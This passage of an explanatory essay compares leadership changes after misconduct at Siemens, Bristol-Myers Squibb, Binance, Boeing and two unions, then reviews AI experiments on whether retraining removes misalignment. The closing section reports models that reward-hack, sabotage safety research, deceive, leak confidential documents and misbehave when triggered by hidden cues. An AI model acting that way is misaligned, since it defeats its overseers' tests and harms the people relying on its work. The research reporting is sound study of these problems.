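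In October 2011 Waigel reported that Siemens had fully implemented all 114 recommendations from his first year. According to Liu, one of these was to review the controls on resellers. Siemens had reviewed them, so Waigel's statement was literally true even though the exemptions remained. Outsiders couldn't have known this at the time, because the monitor's reports were secret. 100Reporters had to sue the Justice Department to get them, and the recommendations were blacked out in the released copies.

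ICIJ's *German media reveals how Chinese bribes for Siemens products flowed* (2018) reports that the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found dozens of Chinese bribery cases involving Siemens distributors, most of them concerning events after the 2008 settlement. One hospital president confessed that, in the year the monitorship ended, a Siemens manager had offered him 2 million yuan, about $300,000. Siemens told 100Reporters that it acts against distributors whenever it finds misconduct, including by dropping them.

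In 2019, the FBI was investigating alleged bribery in medical equipment sales in Brazil, according to sources quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *FBI targets Johnson & Johnson, Siemens, GE, Philips in Brazil graft case* (2019). The SEC had opened an inquiry into similar sales in China, according to Fischer (2019). These were only allegations, and they also involved several of Siemens' main competitors. If they were true, bribery may have been common in the market, and new leaders at one company would have had limited power to change that.

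The later cases mostly involve distributors and local sales staff. Nothing in them resembles the earlier system of secret accounts, which continued even after senior managers heard about the risks. Siemens probably reformed its headquarters much more thoroughly than its sales through resellers. If so, replacing the leaders and rebuilding the controls achieved a lot, but less than the monitor's approval implied.

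### Bristol-Myers Squibb

Bristol-Myers Squibb had persuaded wholesalers to buy more medicine than they needed, a practice called channel stuffing, to make its sales look higher. In a first round of dismissals after April 2002, the company replaced its chief financial officer, the president of its worldwide medicines business and its controller, but kept Peter Dolan, chief executive since 2001.

The June 2005 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey required the company to have a non-executive chairman, add a director acceptable to prosecutors, and provide annual training. It also required a monitor, Frederick Lacey, a former federal judge whom the company had hired as an adviser in 2003. The company had to adopt every recommendation in his reports unless prosecutors agreed to an exception.

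New misconduct followed within about a year, despite three new senior managers, a separate chairman and a monitor. Bristol-Myers was trying to settle a patent lawsuit with Apotex, which wanted to sell a cheaper generic version of the blood thinner Plavix. Under an earlier, unrelated consent decree, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any such settlement, and it warned that it would reject the deal if Bristol-Myers promised not to sell its own generic. A senior executive gave Apotex that assurance anyway, and the company then lied to the FTC about it, according to the Department of Justice's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Pleads Guilty to Lying to the Federal Government* (2007).

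At a Bristol-Myers Squibb board meeting in September 2006, Lacey recommended that the board dismiss Dolan and the general counsel, Richard Willard. The US attorney, Christopher Christie, attended part of the meeting, according to the company. The board removed both men and made James Cornelius, a director since January 2005, interim chief executive. Cornelius had never run the company, but his time on the board made him only partly an outsider.

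Frederick Lacey, the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb, wanted Dolan, the chief executive, removed because he hadn't told the board and management the details of the Apotex deal, as Lacey explained in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Leboeuf Lamb's Frederick Lacey, Bristol Myers Squibb, Unfortunate Events, Window Dressing* (2007). The board also had business reasons to remove him. The company's share price had fallen 56 percent under Dolan, and Apotex had flooded the market with its version of Plavix, according to Smith's *Bristol CEO Dolan gets fired* (2006). In *Bristol-Myers's Board Fuels Takeover* (2006), the chairman called Lacey's advice a factor but "not the driver", because the board had already been considering Dolan's removal. So although this is a rare case of a monitor asking directly for a new chief executive, it was partly an ordinary dismissal for poor results. Another executive,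 Andrew Bodnar, later pleaded guilty over the deal, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Bristol-Myers Squibb Senior Executive Pleads Guilty for Role in Dishonest Dealings*.

The dismissals probably saved the company from prosecution over the channel stuffing. In May 2007 Christie decided that the Plavix conduct had violated the deferred prosecution agreement, which allowed him to revive the old charges. But he concluded that the board had "cured that breach" by dismissing senior executives and taking other steps. The company paid a $1 million fine for the false statements, and the agreement ended on schedule in June 2007. Christie said he was satisfied that the company had complied in full (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, *Statement from U.S. Attorney Christopher J. Christie on Expiration of Deferred Prosecution*, 2007).

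Lacey's final summary, which the Department of Justice (2007) published without the full report, describes a "remarkable transformation" and singles out the company's anti-bribery program as outstanding. Two years later, Christie (2009), in *Prepared Statement by Christopher J. Christie*, told Congress that the corporate culture had changed. He cited reviews from company personnel, including the new chief executive and general counsel, who may have been right but were judging their own work.

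Bristol-Myers's anti-bribery program didn't work well in China. Between 2009 and 2014, sales representatives at the company's joint venture there gave health care providers cash, jewelry, travel and other benefits to increase prescriptions, according to the SEC (2015). Between 2009 and 2013, annual internal audits repeatedly found gaps in the controls, but the company was slow to fix them. It also did not investigate dismissed employees' claims that staff widely used fake invoices to fund the bribes. The company settled for more than $14 million without admitting or denying the findings.

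This misconduct began under Dolan's successors, within about two and a half years of the end of supervision. Bribing doctors is a different offense from overloading wholesalers or lying to the FTC, so the reform may have lasted if the only question is whether the company repeated its earlier offenses. It looks less successful when judged more broadly, because the channel stuffing and the bribery were both improper ways to raise sales, although the SEC's findings don't explain whether the same kind of pressure from above was behind both. Lacey had approved the program on paper before it had to work without supervision.

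### What these cases can't show

None of the three histories can isolate the effect of new leaders. The measures available to an authority include replacing leaders, building new controls, appointing an outside reviewer, and keeping a costly penalty in place until the company reforms. These companies mostly experienced several of these at once, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show which measures were necessary.

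The measures may also depend on each other. A growth cap may persuade the board to hire a new chief executive, who may then make the controls work. If so, giving each measure a fixed share of the credit makes little sense. An authority would still want to know whether the cap and the reviews would have been enough under the old leaders, but none of these companies tried that combination for long.

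When an authority accepts that a company has reformed, it usually means that the company met the conditions it had agreed to, which can be easier than changing its conduct. A company can follow a recommendation to review a risk, for example, without reducing the risk. The officials who judge the result may also have reasons to approve it. Christie had promised that federal oversight would improve Bristol-Myers, so a finding that it hadn't would have been a failure for his office too. Outsiders can rarely check such judgments, because authorities keep bank examinations and most monitors' reports confidential.

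This section includes only companies whose reforms authorities accepted, so it can't show how often replacing leaders works. It leaves out companies that replaced their leaders but never satisfied the authorities.

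## Case histories in which problems continued or returned under new leaders

At Binance, Boeing and two American labor unions, new leaders took over after serious misconduct, but problems continued or returned in another form. Prosecutors obtained the change at Binance through a guilty plea, and court settlements led to a new way of choosing leaders at the unions. Boeing's board made its change without being ordered to. People still dispute whether the later misconduct happened at Binance and at one of the unions, the United Auto Workers.

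### Binance

The United States Attorney's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) sets out the Justice Department's terms for Binance. The exchange would plead guilty to running an unlicensed money transfer business, conspiring to break the main US law against money laundering, and supplying services to Iran without permission. It admitted causing about $899 million of transactions between its US users and people living in Iran. The fine and forfeiture totaled $4.3 billion, after a 20 percent discount on the fine for partial cooperation and remediation.

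Binance also accepted Changpeng Zhao's resignation as chief executive and barred him from any role in running the business. The ban ends three years after a monitor is appointed, and the monitor's term is also three years. The department's choice of monitor became public in May 2024, so the ban should end around the middle of 2027. Richard Teng, the new chief executive, had once run a financial regulator in Abu Dhabi, but he was an insider who had worked at Binance since 2021.

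The most serious claims about the period since then again concern Iran. On February 23, 2026, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Binance's own investigators had found large transfers to Iran-linked wallets, the crypto equivalent of accounts. FXStreet's *Binance sues the Wall Street Journal over Iran linked transaction report* (2026) says Chinese clients had sent $1.7 billion to wallets allegedly connected to groups that Iran supports, such as Yemen's Houthi movement. EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets* says the investigators linked about $1.2 billion of it to four accounts associated with Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong intermediary.

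The *Journal* dated the Blessed Trust transfers to 2024 and 2025. Zhao resigned in November 2023, so if those dates are right, the money moved under Teng, and much of it probably moved while the monitor was working. Newspapers got the figures from Binance's staff, not from the findings of a court or regulator.

The *Journal* also alleged that Binance halted the internal investigation and suspended or dismissed investigators in late 2025. This allegation matters more for reform than the transfers do, because any large exchange will sometimes handle illegal money, and a reformed exchange should act when its staff find it. In March 2026 the company sued the newspaper's publisher for defamation. In its complaint, Binance (2026) denied dismissing anyone for reviewing transactions or raising concerns, and attributed the departures to breaches of its data protection and confidentiality rules. By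 its account, the investigation began with requests from law enforcement and continued after those employees left, and the company then removed the suspicious accounts and reported them. It also said that more than 1,500 people, about a quarter of its staff, work on compliance, investigations and risk.

In both accounts, Binance's staff found suspicious activity and some of the investigators then left. The accounts differ on why they left and whether anyone finished their work. Outsiders can't settle either question from a newspaper report based on unnamed sources or a complaint that presents one side's case.

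In September 2026, federal prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture claim for more than $61 million and alleged that Iran had used cryptocurrency to launder over $1.5 billion of oil money, according to Hindustan Times' *US moves to forfeit over $61 million in cryptocurrency* (2026). Two Chinese entities had allegedly used accounts at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to get the proceeds to Iran. The claim was on the money and did not charge Binance, but a week later The Jerusalem Post's *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*, a Reuters story, reported that prosecutors were also investigating the exchange. According to Bloomberg, they wanted to know whether it had knowingly allowed the trading. Binance replied that it had zero tolerance for sanctions violations and cooperated fully with law enforcement.

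Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, confirmed the investigation in October but gave no details, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). The department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 settlement. It hadn't accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation could end without charges. Binance was still under its monitor at the time (Daodu, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, 2026). If prosecutors proved a violation, it would be recidivism by almost any definition, since the 2023 plea also covered Iran.

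Another allegation followed on December 1. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) summarized a *New York Times* investigation of an executive who had overseen part of Binance's Latin American business. The executive had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected drug trafficking. Company records indicated that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and referred the matter to the Justice Department. Binance's internal investigation didn't establish a motive, and the *Times* found no evidence of criminal charges. The episode counts against the new leaders only to the extent that the delay happened under them.

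A decision by prosecutors not to bring charges may reveal little about Binance's conduct. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, and Binance has a business relationship with World Liberty Financial, the crypto company Trump founded with his sons. Senate Democrats have pressed the Treasury and Justice departments about their oversight of Binance, citing reports of its ties to the administration, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

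### What Zhao's ownership left in place

Zhao lost his job but kept his shares. A private lawsuit, *Leonard Licht v. Binance Holdings Limited* (2024), alleged that he had maintained majority ownership. FintecDaily's *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026), a profile published in November, described him as still the majority shareholder after he had served four months in prison, and put his fortune at an estimated $114 billion. The main plea terms in the government's memorandum don't include a sale of shares.

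A majority owner can normally choose the directors, who choose the chief executive and set that person's pay. Zhao's ban covers operating and managing the business, but the line between managing and voting shares is not clear. Teng has also known from the start that the ban is temporary and that Zhao may come back. In December 2025 Binance made Yi He, who co-founded the company with Zhao and has children with him, co-chief executive alongside Teng.

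None of this shows that Zhao has given anyone instructions. Ownership also gives him a reason to want the company to obey the law, because he could lose more from a second conviction than any manager would. But he had much the same stake before 2023, and it didn't prevent the first conviction. Prosecutors removed Zhao as a manager, but he still has more power over his successors than anyone else does.

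### Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019 and chose David Calhoun to replace him. Calhoun was already part of Boeing's leadership. He had been a director since 2009, including during the MAX's development and both crashes.

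In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because two of its pilots had misled the agency about the software. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors had Boeing report to the government on its own compliance program instead of requiring a monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't facilitated it. If they were right, a new chief executive could have done little about the source of the fraud.

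On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that nobody had recorded the work or put back the four bolts that secured the plug. In June 2025 the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA's supervision.

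In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The blowout itself was not the alleged breach. Boeing replied that it had honored the terms.

Leaving out bolts is a different failure from misleading a regulator, so Boeing didn't repeat the same offense, but pressure to deliver aircraft quickly may have contributed to both. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressured a colleague with delegated safety duties to approve a 737 MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The alleged incident came at least three and a half years after Calhoun took over.

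Boeing's second change of leader went further. Calhoun announced in March 2024 that he would leave, the board's chair decided not to seek re-election, and the head of the airliner business left immediately. In August the board replaced Calhoun with Kelly Ortberg, a retired chief executive of Rockwell Collins, an aircraft parts supplier. By then the FAA had also limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and Boeing had announced that safety and quality would determine 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its airliner business, where financial results had previously counted most.

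The FAA seems to have found progress at Boeing under Ortberg. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some final safety certificates for new aircraft, in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. In December Boeing bought most of Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that had built the fuselage with the faulty rivets. But the production limit and the new bonus plan came before Ortberg, so any improvement isn't entirely due to him. The fifth anniversary of his arrival is also not until August 2029.

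Boeing will also face less outside oversight than prosecutors first planned. In July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. A federal judge rejected that deal in December, partly because of how the parties planned to choose the monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute, in a deal worth about $1.1 billion that replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the case that November but said he disagreed with the outcome, and families of the crash victims challenged the dismissal in an appeals court.

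### The Teamsters

At the Teamsters, the members chose the new leader, rather than a board or owner. Juries had convicted three of the union's presidents since the 1950s, and in 1988 the Justice Department sued the union under RICO over its ties to organized crime. The March 1989 settlement put court-appointed officers in charge of discipline and elections.

In December 1991 members elected Ron Carey in the union's first direct vote for president. Carey headed a New York local of United Parcel Service workers and had spent his career in the union, but he had never been part of its national leadership. He sold the union's private jets and took control of dozens of troubled locals. Meanwhile, the court-appointed officers and the review board that succeeded them removed hundreds of people from the union or its offices, including many with links to organized crime.

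In 1996 Carey narrowly won re-election against James P. Hoffa, the son of one of the convicted presidents. In August 1997 the court-appointed election officer voided the result. The union had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to political groups, and in exchange donors connected with those groups had given money to Carey's campaign. Another court officer barred Carey from the new election, and the review board expelled him from the union in 1998. Three campaign aides pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the union's political director.

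Carey always denied knowing about the scheme, and in 2001 a jury acquitted him of lying to investigators about it. The board and the jury could both have been right, because expulsion from a union requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and the criminal case was about whether he had lied. Whether or not he knew, union money had helped pay for the reform president's campaign.

Unlike the old trouble, this misconduct didn't involve organized crime. The new election system had created a different temptation. Candidates in a national vote needed to pay for mailings to more than a million members, which hadn't been necessary when convention delegates chose the leaders. A reform that changes how leaders win their jobs may also change the kind of misconduct they're tempted by.

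The court officers caught the scheme within months, which they probably couldn't have done without power over the election. Hoffa won the new vote in 1998 and led the union until 2022. In 2004 Edwin Stier, a former prosecutor who ran the union's own anticorruption program, resigned along with his staff and accused Hoffa of backing away from reform. Prosecutors still agreed in 2015 to phase out the supervision over five years, because organized crime no longer controlled the union. The intervention largely achieved its original purpose, but it took about three decades, and the first reform president didn't stay in office.

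### The United Auto Workers

Two former presidents of the United Auto Workers (UAW), Gary Jones and Dennis Williams, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to embezzle union money, some of which was spent on villas, golf and cigars. A consent decree in January 2021 gave a court-appointed monitor, the lawyer Neil Barofsky, six years to investigate and remove corruption. It also let members vote on whether to elect their top officers directly. They voted to do so, and in March 2023 Shawn Fain, a longtime union official who ran against the established leadership, won the presidency by 483 votes.

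Barofsky's dispute with Fain became public in June 2024, when Barofsky told the court that he was investigating Fain and that the union had been slow to hand over documents. The investigation concerned two officers who had run on Fain's slate. Margaret Mock, the secretary-treasurer, lost most of her responsibilities in February 2024, and Rich Boyer, a vice president, lost his oversight of the union's dealings with the carmaker Stellantis that May. In June 2025 Barofsky concluded that Fain had retaliated against Mock because she had refused or been reluctant to approve some spending, including by the president's office. In June 2026 he alleged a pattern of retaliation under Fain. If he is right, the union has a serious weakness, because a treasurer who can refuse payments is one of the main protections against embezzlement.

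The union accuses Barofsky of overreach, arguing that he was appointed to root out fraud and corruption, not to decide how elected officers divide up their work. Fain hadn't acted alone, since the union's executive board had voted to reduce Mock's role. Fain said in 2024 that changing the union's direction was bound to upset people who preferred the status quo. The union's lawyers noted that Barofsky had contacted Fain about the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza before opening the investigation, and suggested that the two were connected, which Barofsky denied. The union has to pay for the monitor's work, including investigations it considers improper.

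Members re-elected Fain in October 2026, four months after the report on retaliation. The vote is evidence against the claim that he had lost the members' trust, but it doesn't settle whether he retaliated, since voters may have cared more about wages and contracts. Carey also won re-election before investigators had finished examining his campaign.

The monitor's findings aren't criminal charges, and they don't accuse Fain of the kind of theft from the union that his predecessors committed. Retaliation would be a different kind of misconduct, though it could make theft easier to hide. A reformer who takes over a hostile organization may also have to move people aside, which looks much like retaliation from outside. The reasons recorded at the time are the best evidence for telling the two apart, so the dispute over documents matters.

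### Comparing the cases

Wells Fargo and Boeing appear twice below because each company changed chief executives twice. "Incentives" means anything that made misconduct less rewarding or reform more rewarding.

| Organization and successor | Who left | Origin of successor | Who chose the successor | Did incentives change? | Outside testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, Sloan (2016) | Chief executive; four directors in 2018 | Insider | Board | Growth cap from 2018 | Required but not completed | Not accepted |
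| Wells Fargo, Scharf (2019) | Chief executive; two more directors in 2020 | Outsider | Board | Growth cap | Two third-party reviews | Accepted in 2026 |
| Siemens, Löscher (2007) | Nearly all top leaders | Outsider | Supervisory board | Partly; resellers could still profit from bribery | Monitor | Accepted in 2012; later bribery cases among distributors |
| Bristol-Myers Squibb, Cornelius (2006) | Chief executive and general counsel | Sitting director | Board | Only while charges were pending | Monitor | Accepted in 2007; bribery in China from 2009 |
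| Binance, Teng (2023) | Chief executive | Insider | Company that the founder still owned | Large penalties; same majority owner | Monitor | Under investigation; no charges |
| Boeing, Calhoun (2020) | Chief executive | Sitting director | Board | Little before 2024 | No monitor | Prosecutors declared a breach |
| Boeing, Ortberg (2024) | Chief executive, chair and head of airliners | Outsider | Board | Production limit and new bonus plan | FAA inspections; consultant | Too early to judge |
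| Teamsters, Carey (1991) | Top officers and many local ones | Insider from the opposition | Members | Direct elections, which brought new temptations | Court officers | Review board expelled Carey; mob control later ended |
| United Auto Workers, Fain (2023) | Two former presidents convicted; incumbent voted out | Insider from the opposition | Members | Direct elections | Monitor | Disputed |

Reform is more closely associated with an outside successor than with anything else in the table. If we count Wells Fargo under Scharf and Boeing under Calhoun, the pattern holds at six of the seven organizations, all but Bristol-Myers Squibb. Authorities accepted reform under outsiders at Wells Fargo and Siemens. They had not accepted it at Boeing, Binance and the unions, where the successors were already insiders or directors when the trouble arose.

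That is much less impressive than it sounds. Suppose somebody tossed a coin to decide whether each of the seven organizations had some feature. There are 128 possible patterns, and 16 of them match the results, or their exact opposite, with no more than one exception. So a meaningless feature would fit this well one time in eight. The table compares five features, and the chance that at least one of five meaningless ones would fit this well is

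1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49

or about even odds. The real odds are probably worse, because we also chose which successor to count at Wells Fargo and Boeing. Counting Sloan instead of Scharf would have removed one of the two outsiders.

Outside testing is hard to judge from the table because it also uncovers misconduct. Three of the four troubled organizations had a monitor or something like one, so a simple count would make monitors look useless or even harmful. Court officers discovered the Teamsters' campaign scheme, and the UAW's monitor made the allegations against Fain. At Boeing, which had no monitor, the public learned of the factory's problems when a panel blew out of an aircraft.

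How much of the leadership was removed doesn't distinguish the cases where problems continued or returned from the others either. Siemens and the Teamsters both lost a large part of their leadership, yet the Teamsters' first new president was later expelled. Who returns or remains may matter more than how many people leave, as in the Italian towns where voters brought back the old politicians. Among the companies, the clearest example is Zhao, who kept his majority stake.

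The role of incentives is better explained than that of any other feature. But only Wells Fargo has worked under a growth cap or production limit until the regulator was satisfied, and it also had a leader from outside and two independent reviews, so its case can't isolate the effect of the limit.

No authority chose the successor in any of the cases in the table, so they don't show whether an authority would choose better successors than a board, an owner or the members. We also can't estimate a success rate from them, because a company that quietly replaced its leaders and then stayed out of trouble would be unlikely to appear among such well-known cases.

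## Experiments on whether retraining removes an AI model's bad behaviour

Researchers can cause misconduct in an AI model, try a remedy on one copy, leave another copy alone, and count the bad answers from each. Nobody can run the same comparison on a company, for example by repeating Boeing's last decade under a different chief executive. Many of the AI experiments test retraining, which changes a model's behaviour but keeps the same model in use. The human equivalent is a chief executive who goes through compliance training and keeps the job. In Garrett and colleagues' study of prosecuted companies, most chief executives kept their jobs, at least in the year of the settlement.

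### What retraining changes

A model responds to a situation by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. To retrain it, a developer collects situations, pairs each with the response it wants, and measures how far the model is from giving those responses:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the desired response)

The loss for an example is 2.3 if the model gives the desired response a probability of 10 percent, and 0.1 if the probability is 90 percent. A program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights a little accordingly, and moves on to the next few examples. In reinforcement learning, the program instead adjusts the weights to favor the model's own highest-scoring attempts.

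Neither procedure measures what the model does in situations outside the training set. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing model has been cheating suppliers, and its developer retrains it on 5,000 honest customer chats. The loss can fall just as far whether the model becomes more honest in general or only when the text looks like a customer chat, so the developer can't tell from the loss which has happened.

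*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unconditional bad behaviour, which appears whatever the input, from conditional bad behaviour, which appears only when something in the input resembles the training data that produced it. Retraining can remove most of the unconditional behaviour and still leave some of the conditional behaviour.

### How little good data it took

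The best evidence that retraining works comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning that the code was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

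Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and then tried to reverse it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and all of them became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. The test had 44 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical.

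Researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After fewer than 150 examples, about 2 percent of the number used to make it misaligned, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

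The researchers' explanation for the damage may also explain why it was so easy to repair. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text. They compared the features before and after the bad training, then artificially turned up each of the 1,000 that had risen most. Ten of them had strong control over misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better.

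On this account, GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text in its original training. Training on insecure code made a villain's answers more likely on all subjects, and a little good data reversed that. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four models whose weights are public. Adjusting single features returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour, and the study traced the features to web pages about villainous characters and domination.

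The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still slightly above their original level after 180 training steps. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. Good examples from another field seem to have stopped the misconduct from spreading without fully removing the original offense. An authority that found a model cheating suppliers would care most about stopping the cheating.

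Wang and colleagues don't claim that light retraining fixes every kind of misalignment. The kind they studied was obvious and was the last thing the model had learned. Misconduct that a model picks up over months of training may well be harder to remove.

### Misconduct that returns in familiar surroundings

Dubiński and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on the same insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful, honest chat answers. On eight standard questions, misaligned answers fell almost to zero. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent. The original GPT-4o gave none.

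That is about 10 answers in 2,400, and they came from two of the eight questions. Most people would call this repair a success. The results were much worse when the researchers mixed good and bad data in one round of training instead of adding the good data afterwards. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions but to 22.3 percent of the questions with the coding instruction.

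An everyday topic can also be the cue. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

In an AI-run organization, the cue could easily be the job itself. A model that learned to cheat while processing invoices will keep seeing invoices at work, so a low rate of misconduct on general questions is weak evidence of how it will behave there. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue. An authority that steps in after the misconduct has come to light has an advantage, because it can test the retrained model with the same kinds of invoices, instructions and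 tools that were involved in the misconduct.

### Good behavior in chats, misconduct at work

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more realistic case than the artificial ones of insecure code and poisonous recipes. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Anthropic let a model learn such tricks on coding tasks from its real training process. The model then sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either.

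Anthropic then used chat-like prompts to give the model ordinary safety training, which scores answers according to human preferences. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment in chat tests fell to zero. As much as 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, so an organization that tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

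Three measures worked better: fixing the tests so that cheating isn't rewarded, including more varied situations in the safety training, and inoculation prompting, which cut the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but it isn't breaking a rule when it does, and apparently it doesn't learn to break rules elsewhere. Anthropic has started using the method to train its Claude models.

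Inoculation prompting and better tests have to be in place while the model is learning, so they resemble designing a sensible bonus plan more than sending an executive on a course after a scandal.

Inoculation can also leave a model with bad behaviour that certain instructions trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it then gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. When the training instructions included the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies almost never gave that name afterwards. But adding the sentence back to the instructions raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and an instruction to *never* adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the behaviour. The leftover effect was smaller in experiments closer to Anthropic's, where the model learned from its own answers or from examples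 that included written reasoning.

Later work has reproduced the main result in some models but not others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that only cheating could pass. Copies that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general. Copies trained with an inoculation prompt also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of copies that had not learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. How far the effects of reward hacking spread seems to depend a lot on the model and the training.

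### Learning the right answers

Jose and Stastny also tried something that resembles a compliance course. If the inoculation message works as an instruction, it might also work as a belief, so they tested whether teaching a model that belief in advance would protect it during later training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, such as news articles, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them before it learned to cheat.

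The model seemed to learn what the documents taught. It defended reward hacking when questioned, kept defending it in debates, and applied the same view when judging its own cheating. But after the cheating training, the copies given the documents were more misaligned than the copies that never saw them. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other copies. The documents had already raised scores on one test before any cheating, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded that test.

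Documents did change the effect of later training when they taught the model something new. When they linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, the copies that later learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that overriding an association the model already has, in this case between cheating and being bad, is harder. The model seemed to have absorbed the lesson in both cases, so its answers to questions didn't show whether the documents would change the effect of later training. The quizzes many companies give at the end of compliance training have the same weakness.

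Training on realistic tasks is more promising. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agent tasks in which a model can score higher by breaking a rule but can also finish without breaking it. Models trained to follow the rules also followed them in new tasks, and they adapted when given wider permissions. But rule-breaking spread to new tasks too, and it could become frequent even when only a minority of the training tasks rewarded it.

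Later training can also undo an improvement. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on versions of a small OpenAI model trained in several stages meant to give them a good character. They lied less about facts after the early stages, which used documents and example answers. After the next stage, reinforcement learning based on a written set of principles, they lied almost as often as the original model. In one test, two of the retrained versions sent confidential documents to an outside address, although the original model declined to do so when given the same prompt.

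Newer models still misbehave when they work as autonomous agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in this role. The training these models had received wasn't enough to prevent this behaviour, though the cases don't test any particular method of correcting it.

### Successors trained on their predecessors' work

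Developers often train a new model on an older model's output, because it is cheap and plentiful. If the older model misbehaved, deleting the bad examples first may not be enough to stop the new model from misbehaving too, as Cloud and colleagues showed in a 2025 experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats that experiment.

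Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preference by training on text that never refers to it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they trained a second copy, the student, on only the numbers, without the teacher's instructions. The student then named owls as its favorite animal far more often than before. The same thing can happen when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning they had the same starting weights.

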